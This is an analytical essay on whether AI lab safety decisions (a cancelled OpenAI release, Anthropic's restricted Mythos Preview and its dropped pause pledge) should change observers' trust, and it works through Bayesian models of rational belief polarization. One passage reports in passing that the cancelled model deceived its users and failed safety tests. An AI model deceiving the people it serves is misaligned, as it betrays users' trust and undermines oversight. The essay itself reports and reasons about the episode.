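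Barez, Newman-Griffis and Baronchelli disagreed about slowing AI down. Barez saw "real momentum" for a slowdown and for an agreement among leading developers, and wanted people to work out how to use a pause well. Newman-Griffis said that slowing development "isn't the point" and that the more companies talk about it, "the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli would slow deployment when companies have not addressed the risks, but continue the research needed to understand those risks.

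International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Michael Sentonas, president of CrowdStrike, argued that a slowdown would not address the core security concerns. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has a commercial interest in that view, though it may still be correct.

None of the four experts said that the announcement had changed his mind about a slowdown, so this is not belief polarization. The announcement gave them little reason to change their minds, because one company's decision about one model is almost no evidence of whether rivals would honour an agreement or whether talk of slowing down delays regulation. The experts already held assumptions about both. Baronchelli and Newman-Griffis are also less opposed than a headline about experts "split on slowdown" would imply, because Baronchelli's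 proposal concerned products, while Newman-Griffis was talking about development as a whole.

Baronchelli used his comparison with cars to defend OpenAI's decision, but it also affects how much credit the company should get. If withholding an unsafe product is the least any manufacturer should do, doing so doesn't show that OpenAI is more conscientious than an ordinary company. Anyone who thinks AI companies usually fall below that standard should be more impressed by the decision than he was.

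### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The restriction was voluntary, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. The favourable reading is that Anthropic gave up sales because the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since provided some support for this reading. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. The result shows that the danger was at least partly real, but not why Anthropic acted.

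The unfavourable reading is that calling a model "too dangerous to release" attracts attention and important customers. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic after a contract dispute with the Pentagon. After the Mythos release, the White House described a meeting with Dario Amodei as "productive and constructive", and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. These benefits offset some of what Anthropic lost by restricting the model, perhaps much of it. They are evidence of motive only if Anthropic expected them, and a company that sincerely feared cyberattacks would also have wanted to work with the government's security agencies.

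Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was probably a weaker signal than OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because Anthropic could still supply the users it selected, whereas nobody outside OpenAI got Astra. This ranking could be wrong if demand for Mythos Preview was much greater, and neither company has said how much revenue it gave up.

Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, compared the situation to letting companies decide how much toxic pollutant to put in a child's drinking water, which he said was the government's decision. His argument does not depend on whether Anthropic was sincere.

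### The proposals to limit capabilities

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

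Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because it can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction.

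People inclined to trust the two companies can point out that rivals were discussing a shared limit in public, and that Kaplan disclosed figures a purely competitive company might have kept secret. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI gives up nothing until others agree, and that a company that designs the rules may do so to suit itself. Barez raised a similar worry in September, warning against companies "capturing regulation for their benefit" through the way outsiders evaluate their models. Newman-Griffis's complaint about companies that talk of slowing down also fits the proposal closely, though he made it two months earlier.

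OpenAI gave up little by making the proposal, so the proposal should hardly change anyone's opinion of the company's motives. OpenAI would give up much more if it accepted a limit that stopped one of its own models while a competitor went ahead. Kaplan's position is at least consistent with his argument in February against stopping alone. If he had rejected the idea of a joint limit, readers would have had more reason to see that argument as an excuse.

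### Commentators who judged both kinds of event

Several commentators criticized a company for one decision and credited it for another. When GPT-6 Astra launched, the publication Transformer ran a critical article about a model whose cyber capabilities researchers could not understand or confidently control. Weeks later it published Jackson's article giving OpenAI credit for cancelling the next model. Transformer did not require its writers to find fault with both decisions, though an outlet's editorial line is not the same as one person's belief.

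Senator Chris Van Hollen is a clearer example because he spoke for himself both times. He had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, and he later welcomed the cancellation of its successor in a post that the Drudge Retort user lamplighter (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*. He added that without mandatory safety and testing standards, the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing", and that he was still waiting for answers about Astra.

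Neither comparison involves a safety retreat in the strict sense, since releasing GPT-6 Astra did not weaken a published commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic is a closer comparison. He trusted its promises less after the company dropped its pause commitment, but he still gave weight to its stand against the Department of War. That is roughly the distinction between acts that require little sacrifice and acts that require a lot. This comparison is also imperfect, because the stand was not a decision to withhold a model.

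Often an observer's opinion is available for only one of the two decisions being compared. In April 2025 OpenAI decided that its framework should no longer cover the risk of large-scale persuasion. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception" was a mistake and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle such misuse through the terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to test before release. Seventeen months later OpenAI gave up some revenue over a model that deceived its users, which is a different problem from mass persuasion. Etzioni's opinion of that decision would help show whether his suspicion of the company's motives can weaken as well as grow.

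These few cases suggest that at least some critics respond to what companies do. But these critics explain their reasons in public and have a reputation for fairness to protect. Critics who dismiss every announcement in a sentence are less likely to appear in a comparison like this.

### When it is fair to discount both

A reader can reasonably pay little attention to a company making or removing a pledge if it can do either with little effort or consequence. Someone who thinks that a company writes and rewrites its policies mainly for public relations should learn little from a new pledge or its removal. But she can't also cite the removal as proof that the company is dishonest, because an event and its opposite can't both support the same view.

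Leahy, Jackson and Van Hollen have a different reason for not changing their views. Their main claim is that no private company should make these decisions alone, and a good decision by OpenAI does not refute it, just as a careful driver does not refute the case for speed limits. Jackson praised the cancellation and called the reliance on OpenAI "idiotic" in the same article. The model had failed its tests, which strengthens the case for outside control, and the company had acted on the failure, which weakens it a little. Jackson can consistently give more weight to the failed tests, provided that he would have been somewhat less worried if the model had passed.

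Evidence can't change an observer's view of a lab if the observer attributes every decision to the same motive in advance. A critic might say that OpenAI releases models out of greed and withholds them for publicity. Either claim could be true on a particular occasion, but if she would accept no act as evidence of sincerity, her opinion isn't based on the company's acts. An admirer can make the same mistake by treating each cancelled release as proof of good character and each broken commitment as a response to circumstances. Both can avoid it by saying beforehand what would change their minds. The critic might name a six-month delay during which a rival takes the lead, and the admirer might name a release that goes ahead after the company's own safety staff have said that the model failed.

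## How rational observers can move apart after the same event

Observers can all reason well and still react in opposite ways when a lab retreats on safety, because they may hold different background assumptions. Jern and colleagues worked out when such differences can and can't make rational people's beliefs diverge.

Contrary updating occurs when two people revise their beliefs in opposite directions after the same event. Their beliefs diverge if the more confident person becomes more confident and the other becomes less so, and converge if each moves towards the other.

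Their simplest example is a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob agree that white is in the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better. Both read the board correctly and reason sensibly from it, although one of them must be wrong about who is playing white.

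### Where background beliefs enter

Jern and colleagues represent such situations as Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the probability of the second depends on the first. A table gives the probabilities for each arrow. Nodes with no arrows pointing to them are called root nodes, and a person has only a prior for these.

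The two imaginary people may differ only in their priors for the root nodes. They must agree on which variables matter, which way the arrows point and what the tables contain. Without this restriction the result would be trivial, because people who disagree about how evidence arises can conclude almost anything from it.

In the simplest network, an arrow runs from the disputed claim, H, to the evidence, D. The two people use the same conditional probabilities for D, so they share a likelihood ratio and must move in the same direction. Adding a third variable, V, doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose H is that a company's leaders put safety first, D is that the company drops a pledge, and V is whether the leaders have a record of accepting losses for safety. Suppose also that V affects D only through H. Two observers who disagree about the record will start far apart on H. But once they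 assume that H is true, or that it is false, the record no longer affects how likely they think the company is to drop the pledge. They therefore still share a likelihood ratio, and the withdrawal moves them in the same direction.

The general proof collects all the differences between the two people in one extra variable, β, which works as a switch. Set to A, it gives the root nodes A's priors, and set to B, it gives them B's. A's likelihood ratio is then

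P(D | H true, β = A) / P(D | H false, β = A)

If every path from β to the evidence runs through H, knowing β adds nothing once H is fixed. β therefore drops out of both terms, which leaves

P(D | H true) / P(D | H false)

for A and B alike. One number can't be above 1 for A and below 1 for B, so contrary updating is impossible.

Observers can diverge when some path from the background beliefs to the evidence avoids H. With three variables, this can happen in three ways. V may affect the evidence alongside H, as the players' colours do in the chess game. V may affect both H and the evidence, while H also affects the evidence. Or V may affect both H and the evidence, with no arrow between those two.

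Such a path is necessary for divergence but doesn't guarantee it. Jern, Chang and Kemp proved in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, that contrary updating can't occur if V is a common cause with only two possible values. The evidence then moves both people's belief in V the same way, and because they agree on how V bears on H, their belief in H moves the same way too. Contrary updating can occur when V has four values. The researchers conjecture that larger networks with a path around H can also produce it, provided that the evidence bears on H.

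### Two observers of a dropped pledge

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real company or person. H is the claim that a company puts safety first when safety conflicts with profit. V is the claim that a lone pause would reduce risk. The two are independent beforehand, so learning about one would tell an observer nothing about the other. The company then drops its pause commitment. All observers agree on how likely this was:

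- 10% if the company puts safety first and a lone pause would reduce risk
- 80% if the company puts safety first and a lone pause would not reduce risk
- 50% if the company does not put safety first, whatever a lone pause would achieve

Observer A starts with 70% confidence that the company puts safety first and 20% confidence that a lone pause would reduce risk. Observer B starts at 40% and 90%. To find a likelihood ratio, each must first work out how probable the withdrawal was if the company does put safety first, allowing for doubt about lone pauses:

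A: (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.66, and 0.66 / 0.5 = 1.32

B: (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.17, and 0.17 / 0.5 = 0.34

A's odds on the company rise from 7 to 3 (70%) to about 3.1 to 1 (75%). B's fall from 2 to 3 (40%) to about 0.23 to 1 (18%). This is belief polarization, because they began on opposite sides of 50% and each became more confident.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
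| The company puts safety first (H) | 70% | 75% | 40% | 18% |
| A lone pause would reduce risk (V) | 20% | 7% | 90% | 83% |

Both observers also become less confident that pausing alone does any good. Each thinks the company may well put safety first, and such a company would probably have kept its pledge if pausing alone helped. They therefore move in the same direction on this claim while diverging on the other. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that some kinds of evidence can make rational people diverge on every issue at once, though only within limits.

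With these numbers, an observer's prior opinion of the company doesn't affect whether that opinion improves or worsens. After the withdrawal, observers should think better of the company if they give V less than about 43%, and worse if they give it more. Even a critic who gave the company a 5% chance of putting safety first would have to raise that figure slightly if they doubted that lone pauses work.

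If the company had kept its pledge, the two people would have converged. A would have dropped from 70% to 61%, because a company that puts safety first would probably have abandoned a useless commitment, and B would have risen from 40% to 53%. Many psychologists have regarded convergence as reasonable and divergence as a sign of bias. Jern and colleagues found no support for this double standard, because any network that permits one also permits the other.

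The example depends heavily on the assumption that a company that does not put safety first has a 50% chance of dropping the pledge. If everyone put that chance at 90%, A's likelihood ratio would be 0.73 and B's 0.19, and both would think worse of the company. Above 80%, the withdrawal would count against the company whatever an observer believed about lone pauses. Critics and defenders of Anthropic may therefore disagree less about pausing than about how likely an ordinary, profit-seeking company would have been to do the same thing.

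The example also assumes that the company's leaders know whether a lone pause would help. Real leaders act on beliefs that may be wrong. If observers thought the leaders had no idea whether a lone pause would help, the observers' own views about pausing would not affect what they inferred from the withdrawal, and they would not diverge. They could still diverge if they disagreed about what the leaders believed. Karnofsky's and Kaplan's public arguments against pausing alone are evidence about those beliefs, even for a reader who finds the arguments unconvincing, if she thinks the two men meant what they said.

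### How often random pairs diverge

Jern and colleagues tested whether divergence requires carefully chosen numbers by running two simulations for each of the three networks that leave a path around H. In each of 20,000 trials, a computer drew the shared probability tables at random, then drew separate random priors for two simulated people. One simulation drew every probability evenly from the range between 0 and 1, and the other favoured values close to 0 or 1.

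The simulated people diverged in 10.0% and 11.7% of trials for the common-cause network, with a four-valued V, and in 4.8% to 9.1% of trials for the other two networks. A proof in the earlier paper shows that convergence is exactly as common as divergence, so the beliefs moved in opposite directions about twice as often as they diverged.

The simulations show that divergence is not an anomaly, but they don't show how often rational people diverge in real life, because people don't draw their assumptions about AI companies at random. The researchers also counted a trial if both beliefs moved by more than a thousandth of a percentage point, so some divergences may be far too small for anyone to notice. The published rates also include divergence between two people on the same side of a question, so belief polarization was rarer than those rates. But disputes about AI safety attract people with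 strongly opposed assumptions, who may diverge more often than random pairs do.

Jern and colleagues suggested getting a better estimate of the real frequency of divergence by collecting networks that describe everyday problems and counting how many produce it. Benoît and Dubra (2019) make a stronger claim in *Apparent Bias*, arguing that we should often expect polarization even in a population of unbiased people.

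### Distrust of the source

Outsiders learn much of what they know about an AI company from the company itself, so their trust in it can serve as V. Ordinary distrust only weakens the effect of a message, as in Druckman and McGrath's model. An observer who becomes more worried when a company calls its model safe must think the company is more likely to say this about a dangerous model than a safe one. If she puts the probability of that statement at 90% for a dangerous model and 60% for a safe one, the likelihood ratio for safety is 2/3, so she becomes less confident that the model is safe.

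*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments on this stronger distrust, called anti-reliability. Participants became more confident in a claim when a reliable source made it and less confident when an unreliable source did. They also rated a source as more reliable if it told them something they expected. People can therefore come to trust sources that agree with them and then give more weight to what those sources say.

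Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, applied a network of this kind to climate change. They surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Across both countries, people who saw this message estimated the agreement at 91% on average, and those who did not estimated it at 57%. Australians who saw the message were also more likely to accept that humans cause warming, and the difference was greatest among strong supporters of free markets. Among the Americans who supported free markets most strongly, acceptance was lower for those who saw the message.

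Cook and Lewandowsky's network has four variables: support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, the claim that humans cause warming, and the scientific consensus. Support for free markets affects both trust and belief in the claim, which in turn both affect whether a person expects a consensus. Support for free markets can therefore affect that expectation through trust, without going through belief in the disputed claim. Jern and colleagues chose their probabilities to illustrate what could happen, but Cook and Lewandowsky estimated theirs from the survey answers.

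Cook and Lewandowsky paid most attention to people who reject human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists. In the fitted model, such a person would put the chance that a scientific consensus exists at 84% in the American sample and 48% in the Australian one. Cook and Lewandowsky took the American figure to mean that these people expect scientists to collude or fall into groupthink. Someone who expects this has no reason to accept human-caused warming on hearing of a consensus.

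A consensus lowers a person's belief in a claim only if they think a consensus is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false, so expecting a consensus is not enough. The American model meets this condition because it gives a consensus less than a 5% chance if humans cause warming but climate scientists are untrustworthy. It is hard to see why untrustworthy scientists would fail to agree on something true. The estimate probably rests on little data, because Cook and Lewandowsky had expected few people to hold that combination of views.

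The evidence that the message backfired is also fairly weak. Cook and Lewandowsky compared people who saw the message with people who did not, so they did not observe anyone changing their mind. By the usual standard, the difference between the two countries was not quite statistically significant for acceptance of human-caused warming (p = 0.060) and barely significant for a question about how much human activity had contributed to climate trends (p = 0.042). Cook and Lewandowsky concluded that only a small number of American conservatives moved away from the message, and noted that an earlier American study had found conservatives moving towards it. They left open whether it is rational to expect a fabricated consensus in the first place.

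Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models for publicity can reasonably treat a cancelled release as no evidence of danger. But to treat it as evidence that the model is harmless, she would have to believe that companies are more likely to cancel a harmless model than a dangerous one.

Distrust can also divide people who share honest evidence with one another. *Scientific Polarization (2017)* describes a model in which simulated investigators report unbiased evidence but still polarize, because they trust those with different beliefs less. The investigators use disagreement as a shortcut for judging reliability, so the model is more informative about sensible people who have no better way to decide whom to trust than about ideal reasoners.

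### Why beliefs come in bundles

Suppose a thousand observers, whose opinions of the company are unrelated to their opinions of lone pauses, learn of the withdrawal in the invented example. Those who doubted lone pauses will think better of the company, and those who believed in them will think worse of it. Afterward, an observer's opinion of lone pauses will predict her opinion of the company fairly well.

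Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, uses "factionalization" to mean that beliefs across a population spread further apart and become correlated, so people end up in camps that disagree about several things at once. The people in his model receive the same evidence and agree on how the beliefs are related, and differ only in their starting opinions.

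Freeborn's example concerns a barometer. People hold different views about whether the air pressure is low and whether the barometer is accurate, and then receive evidence that the barometer shows low pressure. Freeborn simulated 40 people whose initial opinions on both questions covered the whole range, and gave them 20 successive pieces of this evidence. They split into two camps, one believing that the pressure was low and the barometer accurate, and the other that the pressure was not low and the barometer wrong. When he added two more variables, the type of barometer and whether that type is reliable, a population of 60 split into four camps.

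The camps form because a person's opinion of the barometer determines how they revise their opinion of the pressure, and vice versa. Someone who trusts the barometer takes a low reading as a sign of low pressure, while someone who is sure the pressure is high takes it as a sign that the barometer is bad. For the example to work, the second camp must think the barometer is systematically wrong, because they would learn nothing about the pressure from random readings.

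Freeborn also argues that if rational people's separate beliefs spread apart overall, those beliefs must become correlated. He reasons that because everyone has learned the same thing, their complete sets of beliefs, including the connections between them, should move closer together even while their opinions on each separate question move apart. He states the claim strongly in his abstract, but his proof concerns what people should expect on average before they see the evidence, and he accepts in a footnote that a surprising result could have the opposite effect.

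Observers A and B are an example. On Freeborn's measure, where 0 means identical beliefs and 1 means completely opposed ones, the distance between their complete sets of beliefs rises from about 0.43 to 0.50 when the company withdraws its pledge. If the company had kept the pledge, the distance would have fallen to about 0.30. Before the decision, both observers should have expected the distance to fall on average.

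In Freeborn's model, people who reason well about connected questions can still form camps. This suggests that a predictable bundle of opinions, which critics often treat as a sign of tribal loyalty, is not enough evidence of it. The model does not show that real camps form this way, and it leaves out friendship, alliances and social influence, which are all conspicuous in the small world of AI safety. Weatherall and O'Connor, whose work Freeborn discusses, produced similar camps from trust alone. Their simulated people discounted evidence from anyone who disagreed with them, and their beliefs became correlated even though the beliefs were unrelated.

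If Freeborn's mechanism is at work, more evidence about a single question may push the camps further apart. Another withdrawn pledge could strengthen each camp's opinion of the company without settling what one company would achieve by pausing alone. Evidence that settled all the connected questions should bring the camps together, but it is rarely available.

### Whether an assumption can excuse anything

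All these explanations rely on background beliefs that people may never have mentioned. A determined defender could suggest such a belief to justify any reaction, so nobody would ever count as biased. For example, an admirer might think better of a company that drops its pledge and also of a company that keeps its pledge. The defender could explain the first reaction by saying that the admirer believed lone pauses were useless, and the second by saying that he believed a lone pause was useful in that case.

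Jern and colleagues argue that some patterns of belief change are irrational whatever a person assumes. They describe a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify this, because if red counts in favour of the theory, at least one of the other results must count against it.

This test identifies only people who would draw the same conclusion from every outcome. For everyone else, the better reply to the objection is that researchers can measure the assumption separately instead of inferring it from the reaction it is meant to explain. Jern and colleagues did something close to this in an experiment by giving participants the background information that should determine which way their beliefs moved. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) measured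 people's prior beliefs directly, because political loyalty and prior beliefs usually go together and a researcher who records only loyalty can't tell which one explains a person's reaction. Cook and Lewandowsky did not ask participants whether they expected scientists to fabricate a consensus, so the objection still applies to their explanation.

For the dropped pledge, a researcher would have to ask observers how likely a lone pause would be to reduce risk and how likely an ordinary company would be to drop such a pledge. The answers predict which way each observer's view should move. An observer whose view moves the other way either reasoned badly or relied on some further assumption, which the researcher can ask about before the next event.

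The timing of these questions matters because the event changes an observer's view of lone pauses as well as her opinion of the company. Suppose a third observer starts with 70% confidence in the company and 50% confidence that a lone pause would reduce risk. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9, so her confidence in the company should fall to 68%. The withdrawal should also lower her confidence in lone pauses to 24%. If a researcher asked about lone pauses only after the withdrawal and treated her answer of 24% as her starting point, he would calculate that her confidence in the company should have risen, and he would mistake her correct update for bias.

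## What rational updating rules out, and how models of bias differ

The gambler who grew surer of his theory after every spin of the roulette wheel broke a general rule, the martingale property. If a person averages the beliefs she might hold after the evidence, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, the result must equal her belief now. For a claim H and an event D that may or may not happen, the proof takes two lines:

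P(D) × P(H | D) + P(not D) × P(H | not D)

= P(H and D) + P(H and not D) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because if H is true, it is true either with D or without it. So if D would make her more confident in H, the absence of D must make her less confident. Although she can expect to learn something, she can't expect it to raise or lower her confidence on average.

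### If the company had kept its pledge

In the invented example of the dropped pledge, observers A and B were judging whether the company puts safety first. Their assumptions imply that A sees a 61.2% chance of the company dropping the pledge, while B sees a 36.8% chance. Their possible beliefs must therefore balance like this:

A: (0.612 × 0.755) + (0.388 × 0.613) = 0.70

B: (0.368 × 0.185) + (0.632 × 0.525) = 0.40

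The second product in each line covers the case in which the company keeps its pledge. Since A trusts the company more after a withdrawal, A must trust it less if it keeps the pledge. The reverse holds for B, who trusts the company less after a withdrawal.

Some defenders of Anthropic might have trusted it less if it had kept its pledge. A person who accepts Karnofsky's argument that a lone pause would achieve little could take keeping the pledge as a sign that the leaders cared more about appearances than results. But others who praised Anthropic's honesty for dropping the pledge might have praised its integrity just as readily for keeping it. If either choice would have raised their confidence in the same claim, they broke the rule of rational updating.

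A defender of the withdrawal may still be updating rationally. She may think the decision was right without thinking any better of the leaders, in which case she need not have thought worse of them if they had kept the pledge. She may also have thought a withdrawal very unlikely. If she gave it a 5% chance and it raised her confidence by five points, keeping the pledge need only have lowered her confidence by about a quarter of a point, which she would hardly notice. Or she may be judging the company's word and its judgement separately, and would have trusted the first more and the second less if it had kept the pledge.

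Critics face the same requirement. If Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge in February 2026 lowered their opinion of the company, their opinion should have risen slightly during the more than two years that the pledge stayed in place. Perhaps it did, but there may be little record of it, because people seldom post about unbroken promises.

### Polarization that people can see coming

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people's beliefs often break the martingale property, because people can predict how their own opinions will change. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most Oxford students accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that most Harvard students rejected. Choosing Oxford gave Cohen no evidence about the distinction, but after choosing it he could predict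 that he would come to accept the distinction. A graduate deciding between a job at an AI company and one at a group that campaigns for a pause is in much the same position.

Dorst concludes that predictable polarization is incompatible with standard Bayesian reasoning, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. In the models of Jern and colleagues, two people may diverge after an event, but neither can expect in advance that it will move her own belief in a particular direction, because the opposite event would move it the other way. Only someone who already knows which event will occur can predict the divergence.

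Dorst nevertheless thinks it can be rational. Standard Bayesian models assume that a rational person always knows what she has learned and how she should respond to it, but Dorst drops this assumption. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it is rational to think.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has a few seconds to decide whether some letters and blanks can form an English word. They can if a fair coin landed heads and can't if it landed tails. When there is a word, she expects to find it half the time. On the standard account, finding a word makes her certain of heads, and failing to find one lowers her confidence in heads to 1/3. Overall, she finds a word a quarter of the time, so her average confidence is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, as the martingale property requires.

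Dorst adds that strings with a solution look subtly word-like, and that Haley can respond to this without being sure she has noticed it. If she misses a word that is there, the rational confidence is 2/3. If there is no word, it is 1/3, and she can't tell for certain which case she is in. Her average is now

(1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 7/12

or about 58%. She can expect the puzzle to make her more confident of heads, but she has no reason to avoid it, because on Dorst's account she also expects it to make her more accurate.

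Dorst tested this by giving some participants Haley's version of the puzzle and others the reverse, in which a solution meant tails. The first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7%, and the second group's was 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, evidence that was sometimes weak but always easy to interpret, and they diverged much less. The experiment shows that Dorst could predict the divergence, but he acknowledges it doesn't show that the participants could predict it themselves.

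Searching for a flaw in an argument is like searching for a word. A critic who finds a loophole in a company's new policy knows how to interpret it, but if she finds none, she must wonder whether she missed one. A defender who searches the critic's article for mistakes is in the same position. Dorst thinks people can reasonably look hardest at evidence against their own views, because that is where they are best at finding flaws. If he is right, the critic and the defender can both expect their views to move further apart, even though each is trying to be accurate.

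A single search produces only a modest average shift, so Dorst has to relax his standard of rationality to get confident predictions of large changes. He lets Haley forget each string after she has judged it, and requires only that she expect each step to improve her accuracy on the question she cares about. He concedes that his original standard would rule out the result.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, challenges the idea of ambiguous evidence. Its author argues that Haley could assign a probability beforehand to every combination of what is true and what she might observe, including whether the string strikes her as word-like. Her impression would then be ordinary evidence, and she could no longer expect her beliefs to move in one direction. The author accepts that real people can't track so many combinations and may therefore drift predictably, but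 considers the drift irrational. Dorst answers a similar objection in a footnote, saying it assumes that people who can distinguish two possibilities at all can distinguish them with certainty.

A commenter on the reply argued that a gambler could make a guaranteed profit from Haley if she expects her confidence in heads to rise to 52%. Before the search, he would buy two tickets from her, one paying a dollar on heads for 50 cents and one paying a dollar on tails for 48 cents, her expected later price. He would pay 98 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. But Haley still thinks tails has a 50% chance, so she has no reason to sell that ticket early at 48 cents. Dorst proves that bets on terms fixed in advance can't guarantee a loss for someone like Haley. However, with the numbers in Dorst's example, a gambler who bought the tails ticket after each search, at whatever price her new belief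 made fair, would lose on some rounds but gain about 8 cents a round on average.

Dorst and his critic disagree about what perfect rationality requires, but both accept that the beliefs of people who want the truth can drift in a predictable direction. So if the beliefs of people observing AI companies drift predictably, that is evidence that they aren't reasoning as standard Bayesians, but it doesn't show that they wanted a particular conclusion.

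### Always surprised in the same direction

Yudkowsky's advice that other people "not always be surprised in the same direction" follows from the martingale property. Someone who expects the next pledge to disappoint her should trust it less now.

Even in hindsight, a run of surprises doesn't prove that anyone ignored the advice. Suppose a supporter has seen a company keep three pledges and break none. She estimates its reliability with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so she puts the chance that it keeps the next pledge at 80%. The company breaks that pledge, and she lowers her estimate to 67%. It breaks another, and she lowers it to 57%. When it breaks a third, she has been surprised three times in the same direction, though she updated correctly each time. At the start, she would have put the chance of three broken pledges in a row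 at about 3%. Unlikely runs sometimes happen, and people are more likely to talk about them than about mixed records.

Better evidence of a violation would be that her confidence did not fall after each failure, or that she overestimated companies' reliability across many pledges. Ruben Bloom complained that Anthropic employees had offered him one reassurance after another, which is a worrying pattern, but his complaint doesn't include the probabilities that he or anyone else gave those reassurances at the time. Probabilities are also missing from the "Bayes points" that Mowshowitz awarded to people who had said that commitments would not hold. A forecaster who gave failure a 60% chance deserves fewer points than one who said 95%, but should also lose fewer when a company keeps its word.

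Yudkowsky added that people should "tally only how things *end up*", and not count an unfulfilled promise as a refutation of his cynicism. This is reasonable for events with a clear end, but a pledge to pause has none. A company can break the pledge on a particular day but can never finish keeping it, so the tally would include failures as they happened and miss many successes. Setting a deadline for each prediction in advance would solve this.

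### What public evidence can and cannot do

In Danenberg's example of rational people diverging on several issues at once, two people are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. One gives the liberal answer a 62.5% chance of being right on each issue, and the other gives it 37.5%. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's estimate rises to 75% on each issue, and the second's falls to 25%. With two issues and two possible answers to each, evidence of this kind is essentially the only public evidence that can permanently polarize Bayesians on both issues.

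But the liberal also becomes more confident that *both* answers are conservative, from 12.5% to 25%, because the mixed combinations are no longer possible. Danenberg proves that two Bayesians who agree on how evidence arises can't diverge in the fullest sense, which covers combinations of issues as well as each issue separately. If the liberal became more confident that both answers were liberal and less confident that both were conservative, the evidence would have to be more probable in the all-liberal case than in the all-conservative case. For the conservative to move the opposite way, the evidence would have to be less probable in the all-liberal case. Since they agree on these probabilities, at most one of them can move as described. The same reasoning rules out this kind of divergence when the only uncertainty is about a position on a single scale. Danenberg also identifies an intermediate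 form of polarization, which one piece of evidence can cause but an endless series of similar evidence can't sustain.

Observers A and B illustrate the limit. A favours the view that the company puts safety first and a lone pause is useless, while B favours the view that the company does not put safety first and a lone pause would help. Under their shared assumptions, the withdrawal was 1.6 times as probable on A's view as on B's. B must therefore find A's view more plausible relative to B's own than before. The probability B gives A's view rises from 4% to 9%, even though B's trust in the company falls. A survey that asked about trust and pauses separately would miss this. If real critics responded to the withdrawal by finding the defenders' whole view less plausible relative to their own, then either the two sides also disagreed about how probable the withdrawal was on each view, or someone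 reasoned badly.

### Mistaking contrary evidence for support

In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) model bias by changing one feature of a standard Bayesian. In their model, a person starts undecided between two hypotheses, X and Y, and receives independent signals. Each signal points to the truth with a fixed probability greater than one half. Once she leans towards X, she reads signals for X correctly but misreads each signal for Y as support for X with probability q. She doesn't know she misreads signals, and she otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

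Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and q is one half. If she wrongly leans towards X, the 40% of signals that are wrong will support X, and she will misread half of the other 60% as support for X too. So 70% of the evidence will seem to confirm her mistake, and more evidence will tend to make her surer. With signals of this quality, that happens whenever q is greater than one sixth. Rabin and Schrag show that if the bias is severe enough, a person may become almost certain of a false hypothesis even with infinite evidence.

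This person's beliefs drift in a way she can't predict. After one signal for X, she is 60% confident in X. She expects her next belief to average 60%, but an outsider who shares her opinion and knows about her bias should expect it to average about 65%. Asking people to predict their own future beliefs would therefore not expose this kind of bias. Researchers would have to compare many actual changes in belief with the changes the evidence justified.

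The order of the evidence matters too. If she believes she has seen three signals for X and two for Y, she will be 60% confident in X whatever the order. An outsider who knows about her bias would give X about a 47% chance if the signals for X came first, because she may have misread the second and third. If the signals for Y came first, the outsider would give X about a 66% chance, because she came to favor X despite a bias against it. Long-standing critics and defenders of a company should therefore be less confident than they are, while people who have recently changed sides may not be confident enough.

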